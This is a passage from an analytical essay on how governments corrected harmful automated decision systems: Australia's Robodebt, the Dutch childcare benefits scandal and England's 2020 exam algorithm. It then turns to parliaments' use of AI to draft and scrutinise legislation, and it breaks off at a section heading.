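Grant's prediction should hold when people can see the penalties, when the penalties fall on many voters at about the same time, and when those voters can name the rule and the body that could change it. Speed cameras meet these conditions unusually well, because most adults drive, the fine states the limit, and everyone knows who sets it. A welfare agency that wrongly fined a few thousand poor claimants, each with a different calculation, would meet hardly any of these conditions, even if it sent every claimant a letter.

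Custers's prediction should hold best for technoregulation, especially when a private company sets the rule or when people have grown up with it. It should also hold under surveillance if the people punished are few, have no vote or can't find one another. In these cases a bad rule could last for decades without much visible opposition, and perfect compliance would look like consent.

A speed limiter that drivers could override would preserve some of the evidence that speeding gives about badly set limits. New cars in the European Union have had to include speed assistance since July 2024, but drivers can override it or switch it off. A government could collect anonymous counts of overrides for each stretch of road. If drivers on one road overrode the limit fifty times as often as on similar roads, the council could check whether the limit was wrong or drivers were just tempted to speed there.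 Someone outside the ministry would also need to see the counts, since officials who disliked the findings could otherwise leave the limit unchanged.

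## Robodebt: Australia's unlawful welfare debts

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated system to demand money from people it believed it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Australians came to call it Robodebt. The arithmetic behind it was easy to understand, and government lawyers had doubted that it was legal before it began, but it ran for more than four years and through two federal elections.

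### How averaging created a debt

Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed pay for the whole year. The scheme used a method called income averaging. It divided the annual figure by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other half on benefits with no earnings. Their total pay is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. They truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if they failed to declare A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights. If A$1,000 of income would have cut the benefit by A$400 (an invented figure), the false debt is 13 × A$400 = A$5,200. Averaging is reliable only for people with steady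 pay, which people who move on and off benefits rarely have.

The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, asked people to explain the difference. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), anyone who failed to disprove the averaged figure received a demand for repayment. The demands went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips that were several years old.

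The department collected the money by reducing later benefits, keeping tax refunds and taking money from bank accounts. Felicity de Somerville, a mother in Melbourne, lost A$11,500 from her account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) that the government claimed a total of at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people had been overpaid, but averaging couldn't show which ones.

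### The warning that Cabinet did not see

A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that welfare payments legally depended on actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, was told in a briefing that the plan would need new legislation.

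By early March the proposal for Cabinet said it needed no new legislation. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, as part of a package that ministers expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The anti-corruption commission later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing this proposal. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by never asking why the legal problem had disappeared within a few weeks. Morrison rejects that finding.

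### Complaints and tribunal rulings

By the end of 2016 the public was heavily criticising the scheme for the harm it caused. In January 2017 Human Services paused it to fix problems with how it treated recipients, but the question of whether it was legal remained. The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness, cruelty and probable illegality were apparent by then, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed it.

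Ministers worked to discredit the complaints. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, used information about individual recipients in the media to distract from the scheme's problems. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power. It also found that Christian Porter, then social services minister, misled the public about the rate of complaints. The New Daily (2023) reported the finding that the scheme would probably have ended if Porter had asked for advice on its legal basis in early 2017.

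Some recipients took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. The tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the department kept using averaging for everyone else.

The rulings also stayed private because neither department appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the cases public, as The Canberra Times explained. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at Human Services, admitted that she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). A claimant could therefore win on the point that made the whole scheme unlawful without changing how the next claimant was treated.

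### An investigation that helped the scheme survive

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the scheme in early 2017. On 16 January the Ombudsman's staff met Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, who did not tell them about the 2014 legal advice. The department later handed over the advice but wrongly said the scheme had changed since then. It withheld the original instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the scheme had not changed. The anti-corruption commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

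The Ombudsman's office could have done more with what it had. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, still doubted that the scheme was lawful, and told the Royal Commission that he should have sent the question to a tribunal. A draft of his office's report raised the legal question, but the final version did not, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). Human Services officials "effectively co-wrote" the report, according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022), and one of them readily admitted trying to influence it.

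After the report was published in April 2017, the scheme resumed and Tudge cited the report to defend it. The Canberra Times reported that the Royal Commission found the investigation "did more harm than good" because the scheme's supporters could use it to deflect criticism. This comes close to "legitimacy laundering", although the outside reviewer was real and independent.

In 2018 the head of Human Services raised concerns with the department's chief lawyer about whether the scheme was lawful. The scheme ran for at least another ten months.

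### The lawsuits that ended it

In early 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, helped Madeleine Masterton challenge her debt in the Federal Court. The department withdrew the debt, which left the judge with little to decide. Legal Aid then brought a second case for Deanna Amato and kept it going.

To defend these cases, the government had to convince a judge that averaging was lawful. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, its top legal adviser on court cases, told it that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. Eight days later, with the government's consent, the court declared that Amato's debt was invalid. In 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt based on averaging and refund what it had collected.

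The Federal Court succeeded where the tribunal had failed partly because its judgment would be public and would make hundreds of thousands of similar debts very hard to defend. The departments couldn't ignore the judgment or help write it. The process took less than a year after Masterton sued, so a similar case in 2017 might have spared people two years of debts. But few benefit recipients can afford to sue the government over a few thousand dollars, and the department could end an awkward case by dropping the debt.

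### What the 2022 election changed

Robodebt outlasted the elections of 2016 and 2019 and had ended before Labor defeated Morrison's government in May 2022. Labor had promised a Royal Commission, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, and a Senate inquiry had also called for one in *Accountability and justice*. Had Morrison won, he probably would not have ordered an inquiry into a scheme he had taken to Cabinet himself. So although the 2022 election did not stop the scheme, it made a large difference to what the public learned and who got compensation.

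Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the inquiry and reported in July 2023. Many of its 57 recommendations address the failures described above (Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, 2023). The inquiry recommended that cabinet proposals include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. It also recommended that departments have a system for spotting important tribunal rulings and showing them to senior officials, that the tribunal's successor publish those rulings, and that officials have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

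Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. Hundreds of people complained, and the commission's inspector found that a conflict of interest had compromised the decision, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. A deputy commissioner then took the case. On 11 March 2026 the commission announced that two of the six, Withnell and Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It cleared the other four, including Morrison.

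Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution on the commission's findings. The commission could make witnesses answer its questions, but prosecutors can't use key admissions obtained that way, and the commission judged the remaining evidence too weak for a criminal trial.

Officials, rather than software, blocked the channels that should have stopped Robodebt. They hid legal advice, left rulings unread and helped to edit a report about themselves. Automation did its damage earlier, by letting the department issue huge numbers of debts and leave recipients to find the mistakes. But the people running the scheme understood its method. The lawyers in 2014 could see the problem from a description of the plan, which might not have been possible if a machine-learning model had set the debts.

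### Compensation

The Federal Court approved the first class action settlement, of A$112 million, in June 2021. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. The lawyers used them to reopen the case, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, SBS reported. That is fewer than three in ten of those who had received unlawful debts. After A$35 million for the company that helped fund the litigation, the compensation averages about A$3,500 per registered person. The first settlement had not required people to register, and one objector told the court that many of the poorest claimants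 would not realise they now had to do so.

Claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 available for psychiatric injury. The settlement also covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness because of the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death. The fixed payments should arrive by March 2027. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, individually assessed payments should begin only in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended.

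### How much did Australia correct?

Robodebt counts as a case of correction because the government stopped using averaging to raise debts and refunded the money. The correction came almost five years after the first legal warning, too late for some people. Beach noted many documented cases of deaths connected to the debts.

Australia was not hollowed out either, because ministers had effective control of the scheme throughout and could have ended it at any time. When they finally did, officials carried out the order, since they only had to stop using a simple calculation. The failure was in the channels through which the people harmed could reach ministers.

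Hundreds of thousands of people had reason to object, but for years most objections went through departments that wanted the scheme to continue, so they were likely to fail for the same reason. A thousand more complaints to the same officials would probably have achieved less than one more lawsuit. The Royal Commission recognised this when it asked the government to consider the public value of legal aid and community legal centres in deciding their funding.

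Some of the law and procedure has since changed. The anti-corruption commission said it made no recommendations of its own because the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman. Those changes should make it harder to repeat what Withnell and Wilson did.

By late 2026 Australia still had no general law on automated decisions. The Royal Commission had asked the government only to "consider" one. The government accepted that recommendation in 2023, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, but this did not commit it to passing a law. A public consultation ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that the attorney-general would develop a framework, as Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*. A narrower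 rule takes effect on 10 December 2026 and requires privacy policies to describe significant decisions that computer programs make using personal information.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September 2026 that would go further. It would make agencies assess the risks before automating decisions, explain automated decisions to the people affected, and let staff override high-risk systems. It would also create a public register of the systems and let the Ombudsman audit them, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks parliament. Its chances look poor without government support. Four of the five other Chaney bills that OPAX lists have lapsed or otherwise left the parliamentary agenda. Parliament can act quickly when the government wants it to. That same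 month, it took a week to pass a law protecting the Robodebt settlement payments, as OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records.

Chaney's main example is a tool that sets the level of home support for older people. For most of a year, staff could not override its results even when they thought them wrong, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. Complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate then forced the government to allow changes to "clearly incorrect" results. This correction came much faster than Robodebt's, which suggests that politicians and the press had become quicker to recognise this kind of problem. But the government had still introduced a system that gave staff too little power to correct mistakes.

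In October 2026 the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of the most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that the department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to apply social security policy. The department promised IT changes and better training, but welfare advocates said it had not shown that it had fixed the unlawful decisions. The Royal Commission had recommended that agencies let independent experts examine the rules behind such systems, which could have allowed them to check whether the unlawful decisions had been fixed, but no general law yet requires agencies to do so.

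## Dutch childcare benefits and England's 2020 exam grades

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority demanded ruinous repayments from parents who had claimed childcare benefits, a scandal that lasted even longer than Robodebt. In England, the government dropped an exam-grading algorithm four days after students received their results. Both countries had free elections, a free press and independent courts, so something else must explain why England acted so much faster.

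### What the Dutch algorithm did

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance and checks claims later. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to help choose which claims to check. The model learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and gave each new application a score. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications by hand, but they could not see why a score was high.

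From March 2016 to October 2018, the model used whether the applicant was a Dutch national as an input. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also used nationality outside the model, for example by searching for claimants of a particular nationality when they suspected organised fraud.

A high score led only to a check. The size of the debt depended on how officials and judges read the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers 90 percent of it, or €10,800. The parent should pay the other €1,200 but pays only €1,000. A proportional rule would count the €11,800 that the childminder actually received, cut the benefit to €10,620 and leave the parent owing €180. The tax authority instead held that a parent who had not paid the full share had no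 right to any benefit, and demanded all €10,800. (These figures are invented.)

The law did not clearly require this. But the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the strict reading for years, even when lower courts tried a milder one. Because the top court was itself wrong, parents who appealed had very little chance of winning. In Robodebt, the tribunals had mostly ruled correctly, but the departments ignored them.

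The model played no part in many families' troubles. In 2013, after news reports that Bulgarian gangs were collecting Dutch benefits, members of parliament demanded tougher action against fraud. The next year, a fraud team stopped payments to about 300 families before assessing their individual claims, because they all used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. Officials lost or ignored parents' documents and gave judges incomplete files. They also labelled thousands of parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from ordinary payment plans.

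The model affected which parents were harmed more than how severely. If the tax authority had chosen applications at random, it would probably have checked fewer foreign nationals, but the parents it checked would have faced the same demands. If repayments had been proportional to mistakes, the biased model would still have led to too many checks on foreign nationals, but a small mistake would have cost them a small sum.

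### How the scandal came out

The Eindhoven families shared a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, who noticed that the tax authority had treated them all the same way. In March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the tax authority had wrongly stopped one family's benefit. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, then wrote a memo advising her superiors to compensate the group, but they set it aside. That August the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for 232 of the families, also without success.

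From 2018, journalists at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported repeatedly on the affair. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions when the ministry's answers were incomplete. Omtzigt belonged to a governing party, which made it harder for ministers to dismiss the questions as opposition tactics.

The Council of State did the most to correct the policy when it abandoned the strict reading on 23 October 2019. From then on, the tax authority had to reduce benefits in proportion to the mistake. In December, parents who had asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text, and the minister responsible resigned.

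A parliamentary inquiry questioned ministers and officials under oath in November 2020. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, came out on 17 December and blamed the cabinet, the tax authority, the courts and parliament itself. Five days later the cabinet promised every wronged parent at least €30,000. It resigned on 15 January 2021, two months before a scheduled election.

That election changed very little. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party gained a seat, Leijten's Socialists lost five of their fourteen seats, and the same four parties formed the next government. The strict rule was already gone and the cabinet had promised the money, so a different result would probably not have stopped the harm any sooner.

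A later election had more effect. Omtzigt founded a new party, which won 20 of the 150 seats in November 2023 and joined the government. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister in charge of compensation. The party has since lost all its seats, but Palmen has stayed in office without a party. She said in NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* that she hoped to make her job unnecessary by the end of 2027.

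### Compensation by late 2026

Palmen (2026), in *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, a progress report to parliament, counted 69,577 applicants by the end of 2025. The government had recognised 43,753 of them as wronged and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each. About 60 percent got only the €30,000 minimum.

By then the operation had cost about €6.9 billion of its €11.3 billion budget, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to parliament. Only about €1.7 billion of the spending was basic compensation. The operation also pays off parents' debts, covers further damages, and supports their children and former partners.

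The compensation agency has made many mistakes of its own. Its quick first check rejected 14,805 parents whom a fuller assessment later recognised, a third of everyone recognised so far. At the end of 2025, 8,703 objections were still open. By then, judges had ordered the agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

In June 2026 the Council of State concluded that financial penalties for lateness no longer gave the agency an effective incentive. In a July letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), Palmen accepted that the system could not handle so many claims on time. The courts had the formal authority to set deadlines, but the agency often failed to decide even when ordered to. The cause was a shortage of staff, not software, because the work required people who could reconstruct what had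 happened to a family years earlier.

The government still aims to compensate every parent financially by the end of 2027. By June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had claimed extra damages for losses such as income or a home, and the government expected about 26,000 to do so in all. Most choose to go through SGH, an independent foundation, although the ministry's own online service is faster. SGH was closing about 300 claims a month but needed to close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In October, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government was expected to miss its target and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

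The state may also owe money to more people. In late November, a court in The Hague held in an interim judgment that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one affected mother and could have foreseen that they would be harmed (Van Arendonk, 2026, *Rechter oordeelt*). On 3 December, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, members of three parties, questioned the government about the ruling (2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*). Separately, NPO Radio 1 reported that independent investigators are examining sensitive files that the finance ministry had not shared with a parliamentary inquiry.

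### Did the state pay too many people?

In 2020 officials believed that the tax authority had no reliable record of the letters it had sent. The authority had cut off many parents for failing to answer requests for documents. If a parent said that no letter had come and officials could find no copy, they accepted this and recognised the parent as wronged. Some staff doubted that so many letters had gone missing. In the summer of 2024 the ministry learned of a record of letters sent and replies received, according to Palmen's earlier letter of 17 March, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026).

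In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. That would be nearly half of those recognised. In a July letter, Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. The record shows that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how a parent responded. Some replies also went missing, especially when parents handed in papers at an office. Once officials found one reason to recognise a parent, they stopped looking for others, so a parent recognised for a mistaken reason might still qualify.

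These objections make NRC's figure uncertain, but they don't show that it is far too high. Palmen refuses to reassess the parents, because that would cause distress and delay, and says they can keep the money. She will use the record only in objections, appeals and lawsuits. The government could get a better estimate by reassessing a random sample of a few hundred volunteers and guaranteeing that none of them would lose money. Volunteers might differ from other parents, but even a rough figure would help parliament design the next compensation scheme.

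### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. Students still needed grades for their A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade in each subject and to rank the students from strongest to weakest. Ministers wanted results roughly in line with earlier years, but the teachers' estimates were much higher. Ofqual's model therefore used the teachers' rankings but not their estimates for groups of more than about fifteen students.

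The model worked out how many of each grade a school should get. In a simplified form that assumes complete records,

share = C + (q − p)

where C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in the subject in recent years, q is the share that this year's students would be expected to get from their earlier exam results, and p is the same prediction for the past students.

A hypothetical history class has 20 students, at a school where 10 percent of past students got an A, 30 percent a B, 40 percent a C, 15 percent a D, and 5 percent failed. If this year's students did as well in earlier exams as past students had, q equals p and the school gets two As, six Bs, eight Cs, three Ds and one fail. The model assigns these grades in order of rank. The third-ranked student gets a B, even if every teacher expected an A, and the lowest-ranked student fails because 5 percent of past students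 failed. If the class had done better in earlier exams, so that the predicted share of As rose from 12 to 17 percent, the school would get 10 + 5 = 15 percent As, or three, and the third-ranked student would get an A because of the whole class's earlier results.

Students in very small groups kept the grades their teachers gave them, since past results are a poor guide to how five students will do. Private schools had more of these groups. The share of A and A* grades at private schools rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.0 at state comprehensives.

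Students received their grades on 13 August. About 39 percent of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates, mostly by one grade, and about 2 percent were higher. National results were better than the year before, so the model was not harsh on average. But students lost university places because of other students' results in earlier years, and a strong student at a school with weak past results had little chance of a top grade.

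Students protested outside the Department for Education and in Parliament Square. Lawyers prepared court cases, and MPs from the governing party complained. On 17 August the government and Ofqual gave each student the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's grade. They did this before any judge had ruled on the model and with no election near. Ofqual's chief regulator and the department's top civil servant soon left their jobs, while the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, stayed for another year.

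### Why England was faster

In July a parliamentary committee warned that the model could be unfair, but no student could yet point to a lost grade. On 13 August hundreds of thousands of people got their results at once and could compare them with their teachers' expectations and their friends' grades. Dutch parents, by contrast, received separate demands over many years, and a parent who got one could easily assume that the mistake was their own.

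But finding out at the same time was not enough to force a quick reversal. The Eindhoven families lost their benefits at about the same time, used the same childcare agency and shared a lawyer. Their case helped expose the wider scandal, but the strict rule stayed in place for another five years. French drivers also faced the lower speed limit on the same day, but their government took about eighteen months to give way.

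Affecting many people was not enough to bring a quick reversal either. Ofqual's model lowered about 280,000 grades, but Robodebt affected even more people and continued for years. Australian welfare recipients and Dutch parents had trouble getting officials to believe them. The Dutch tax authority already suspected the parents of fraud, so it could treat their denials as what a fraudster would say. Nobody suspected the English students of cheating, their teachers' estimates supported them, and many had parents whom MPs were used to hearing from.

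The Dutch government's responses before and after a parliamentary inquiry provide a test of this explanation. The parents' complaints hardly changed between 2017 and 2020, but five days after the inquiry confirmed them, the cabinet promised each parent €30,000. That was about as fast as England's reversal. The approaching election may also have hurried the cabinet, but the earlier delay is still hard to attribute to the Dutch state being unable to act quickly.

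England could replace the algorithm's grades so quickly because Ofqual already had a teacher's grade for every student. Mock exam results proved harder to use. Just before results day, ministers promised that students could appeal on the basis of these exams, which schools set for practice. But schools had run them in different ways, and some students had never taken them. Ofqual published rules for the appeals on 15 August and withdrew them within hours. Students were still protesting two days later, when the switch to teachers' grades ended most of the dispute.

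Scotland's case supports the same explanation. Scotland had also lowered many teachers' estimates, published its results on 4 August and restored the teachers' grades a week later, so English ministers knew before their own results day that a reversal was possible. They also had a deadline, since universities were filling their places and term was about to start.

The lack of a substitute explains why compensation has been so slow, because no file contained the right amount for each parent. The flat €30,000 was a crude substitute that let the government start paying quickly, but it also made recognising someone by mistake more expensive. The lack of a substitute does not explain why the Dutch took so long to correct the strict rule, since a proportional calculation was simple and the Council of State could have required it years earlier.

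Replacing the model's grades with teachers' grades also caused problems in England. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38 percent, from 25 percent in 2019, and popular universities had more qualified applicants than places. Ministers could still make the switch because the teachers' grades already existed. If Ofqual had trusted its model enough to ask schools only for rankings, students would have had the same complaint, but ministers could have offered them little more than an exam in the autumn.

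## Parliaments that use AI to draft and check laws

Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten spent years asking what the Dutch tax authority was doing to parents, largely because they did not have the ministry's files. Software that reads thousands of pages in minutes might have shortened their search, but it could equally have helped the ministry write longer, smoother answers. AI could therefore strengthen or weaken legislatures in relation to governments. Most parliaments have so far used it for office work that does neither.

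### Mostly transcripts and summaries

About 88 percent of parliaments use AI, according to preliminary survey figures in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) by the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of national parliaments. The figure doesn't measure how much they use it, since a parliament that uses AI only to transcribe debates would count the same as one that uses it to draft bills.

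COSAC, the conference of EU parliaments' committees on EU affairs, surveyed the parliaments in early 2026 for its *45th Bi-annual Report*. Of the thirty chambers that said what they used AI tools for, eighteen used them to draft or summarise documents, sixteen for research and fourteen for translation. Only five used them to analyse bills: both Belgian chambers, the French and Italian senates, and Malta's parliament. None used them to manage letters from citizens.

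The evidence that these tools work well is thin. In the same survey, 24 of 33 chambers reported that AI saved time in drafting or research, but 26 named accuracy or reliability as a main risk, and Denmark's parliament thought it too early to know the benefits. Albin (2026) reports that about 250 people at Germany's Bundestag had transcribed 2,344 hours of meetings with one tool by 2025. Anyone can check a transcript against the recording, but an error in a bill summary is harder to catch because a reader has to know the bill to notice what is missing.

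The IPU's guidelines advise parliaments to use AI to support human deliberation, not replace it, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Inter-Parliamentary Union Guidelines for AI in parliaments*. But when officials from 23 parliaments met in Rome in May 2026, they described staff and members using unapproved personal AI accounts, the IPU reports. Some members had bought AI tools with their parliamentary allowances. Banning unapproved use rarely worked, and several parliaments did better by offering an approved alternative.

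The final survey report, published in November 2026, covers 118 chambers in 89 countries. Rey (2026), in *Governance, Data, Technology*, criticises it for assigning responsibility for AI mostly to parliamentary staff. According to the report itself, accountability "remains largely unaddressed". If an AI summary leaves out an important clause, the member who relied on it can blame the official who chose the software, whom voters can't remove.

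### Italy's Chamber of Deputies

Italy's Chamber of Deputies has tried to build tools for lawmaking. In 2024 it invited proposals for generative AI, according to Apolitical's *Italy's Chamber of Deputies testing generative AI to help draft legislation*. Its staff had to compare each draft with Italian law, EU law, court rulings and parliamentary records, all kept in different places. A sound draft could be out of date a month later.

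Il Sole 24 Ore describes the three winning projects. Legislab, from Milan's Polytechnic and the Einaudi Institute, analyses existing legislation for the Chamber's offices. GenAI4Lex, from a group of universities and Italy's national research council, helps deputies draft bills, analyse amendments and check a text against existing law. DepuChat answers citizens' questions using the Chamber's websites.

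Some of these checks are much easier than others. If a bill repeals a clause that three other laws cite, software can list all three, and an official can confirm the list in minutes. It is harder to check whether a bill respects the constitution, because judges disagree on such questions. A tool that gave both answers in the same confident tone would mislead deputies most on constitutional questions, where they need the most help.

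The Chamber also has a narrower tool for amendments. IPU's *Computation of amendment similarity scores* (2024), by the Chamber's IT department, describes how officials store amendments in a database, number them and put them in voting order before software scores how similar they are. Staff can use the scores to group near-duplicates, but they still have to read the amendments, because two that differ only in "may" and "must" will score as almost identical. Mistakes could matter, because Italian parliamentary practice sometimes lets one vote decide every amendment with the same content.

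Parliaments need software to manage amendments. In 2015 Roberto Calderoli, an opposition senator in Italy, used a computer program to generate about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform. No one could have read them all, and the Senate's president ruled them out. The Italian Senate now has software for managing amendments, and it told COSAC it worries about people using AI for procedural obstruction. A language model could write thousands of amendments that differ in substance, and a Senate president could not dismiss those so easily.

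Taglialatela, in *Da Montecitorio*, describes pilot projects at the Chamber that use certified data under human oversight. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the Chamber's guidelines for deputies require more oversight where the output has greater effects, and warn about invented case law. These rules are sensible, but they don't show how often GenAI4Lex misses a conflict between two laws. The Chamber could measure that by running the tool on old bills in which courts later found conflicts. The IPU notes that a "use case" in its published collection describes how a system should work, so an entry there doesn't prove that the system works or that deputies use it.

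### Brazil's Chamber of Deputies

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has been developing its Ulysses AI tools since about 2018. They sort bills by subject, find earlier bills similar to a new one, and send deputies' requests to the right specialists among the Chamber's permanent advisers, who then write the requested text. Legislative staff therefore still do the drafting, and an adviser who receives a request on the wrong subject will notice at once.

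Ulysses also groups the comments that citizens leave on bills through the Chamber's website. This may be its most useful function for democratic feedback, since no deputy can read tens of thousands of comments. Grouping could show that 400 people have described the same flaw, but it could also hide a single comment about a rare, serious harm in a large group labeled "against". A deputy's staff could reduce this risk by reading a random sample from each group, along with the comments that fit none of them.

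Brazil also has the best-known case of a law written entirely by AI, in the city council of Porto Alegre. Unbias the News' *Is AI becoming democracy's little helper* dates the bill to June 2023. Councillor Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for a bill to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters, and submitted the result unchanged. The council passed it unanimously. Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role only after the bill became law, and said that colleagues would never have put it to a vote if they had known.

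The councillors had the full text and could have rejected any clause, so they lost no formal authority. But they probably read it assuming that a colleague had thought about each sentence. If that assumption is wrong, a short bill about water meters does little harm, but a tax code could do a great deal.

### Who writes the draft, and who has time to read it

In most parliamentary democracies, the government writes the important bills. Its ministries have the data on who pays a tax or receives a benefit, and far more staff than the parliament. Legislators react to a text the government has drafted, much as the Ming emperors reacted to their secretaries' drafts. The government often controls the parliamentary timetable as well.

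The US budget law of 2025 shows how legislators can vote for a bill without knowing what is in it. The House passed its version, which ran to more than 1,000 pages, by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known it would stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and that she would have voted no if she had. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. At three minutes a page, 1,000 pages take 50 hours to read. Any competent AI tool could have found the clause in a minute, at almost no cost to her office.

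AI analysis should help understaffed legislatures most. As an invented example, suppose two parliaments each receive 200 bills a year, and one analyst can study 40. A parliament with ten analysts can already study every bill, while a parliament with one can study only 40. If AI made each analyst five times as fast, the first parliament could study its bills more thoroughly, but the second could study all 200. Opposition parties and independent members would also gain, because they usually have fewer staff than the governing party and no ministry to ask.

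This argument holds only if the government doesn't also write five times as much. If AI let ministries produce 1,000 bills, regulations and amendments a year, the single analyst could again study only a fifth of them. The analyst must also be able to tell when the tool is wrong. The officials who met in Rome identified capacity as the main barrier, especially in smaller and developing countries, and the least digitally advanced parliaments had almost no rules for AI. So the parliaments that could benefit most from AI are often the least able to do so. The officials also worried that junior staff would no longer learn parliamentary procedure by doing the routine work that AI now does.

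Data may matter more than the model, because parliaments and ministries can rent much the same language models, but only ministries hold the records of what happened to, for example, last year's benefit claimants. PSA Parliaments, a group of academics who study legislatures, warns that faster AI adoption by governments could turn parliaments' weak data systems into an imbalance of power. It cites a 2024 finding that fewer than half of parliaments had compatible legislative data systems that could support advanced analysis. A statutory right to query a ministry's anonymised records would probably help parliaments scrutinise it more than a better chatbot would.

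A parliament that rents a model also risks losing it when the supplier switches it off. This had just happened to one parliament at the Rome meeting, which had to find and test a replacement at short notice. It was only a nuisance because that parliament had other ways of doing the work, but a parliament that had let its analysts go would have been unable to check bills until the replacement was ready.

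Reading a bill faster also does not help legislators if the rules prevent them from voting on its individual parts. In December 2018 the Italian government replaced its entire budget bill with a new text and made the vote on it a confidence vote. The Senate passed it within about a day. Opposition senators complained to the Constitutional Court that they had no chance to examine the text. The court dismissed the case but warned that it might not tolerate such methods in future. AI could have given every senator a summary that night, but they still could not have changed a clause without bringing down the government.

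Impakter's *Can AI Strengthen Democracy* discusses what the IPU calls a "Shadow Legislature", in which the executive holds most of the AI capability and parliament falls behind. It argues that Italy does not fit this description because its parliament has developed more AI tools than most. The 2018 budget vote suggests that counting tools is a poor test. A better test would be to count the government bills that parliament amends against the government's wishes, and see whether that number rises once deputies have the tools.

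### The Emirates' plan and Albania's "minister"

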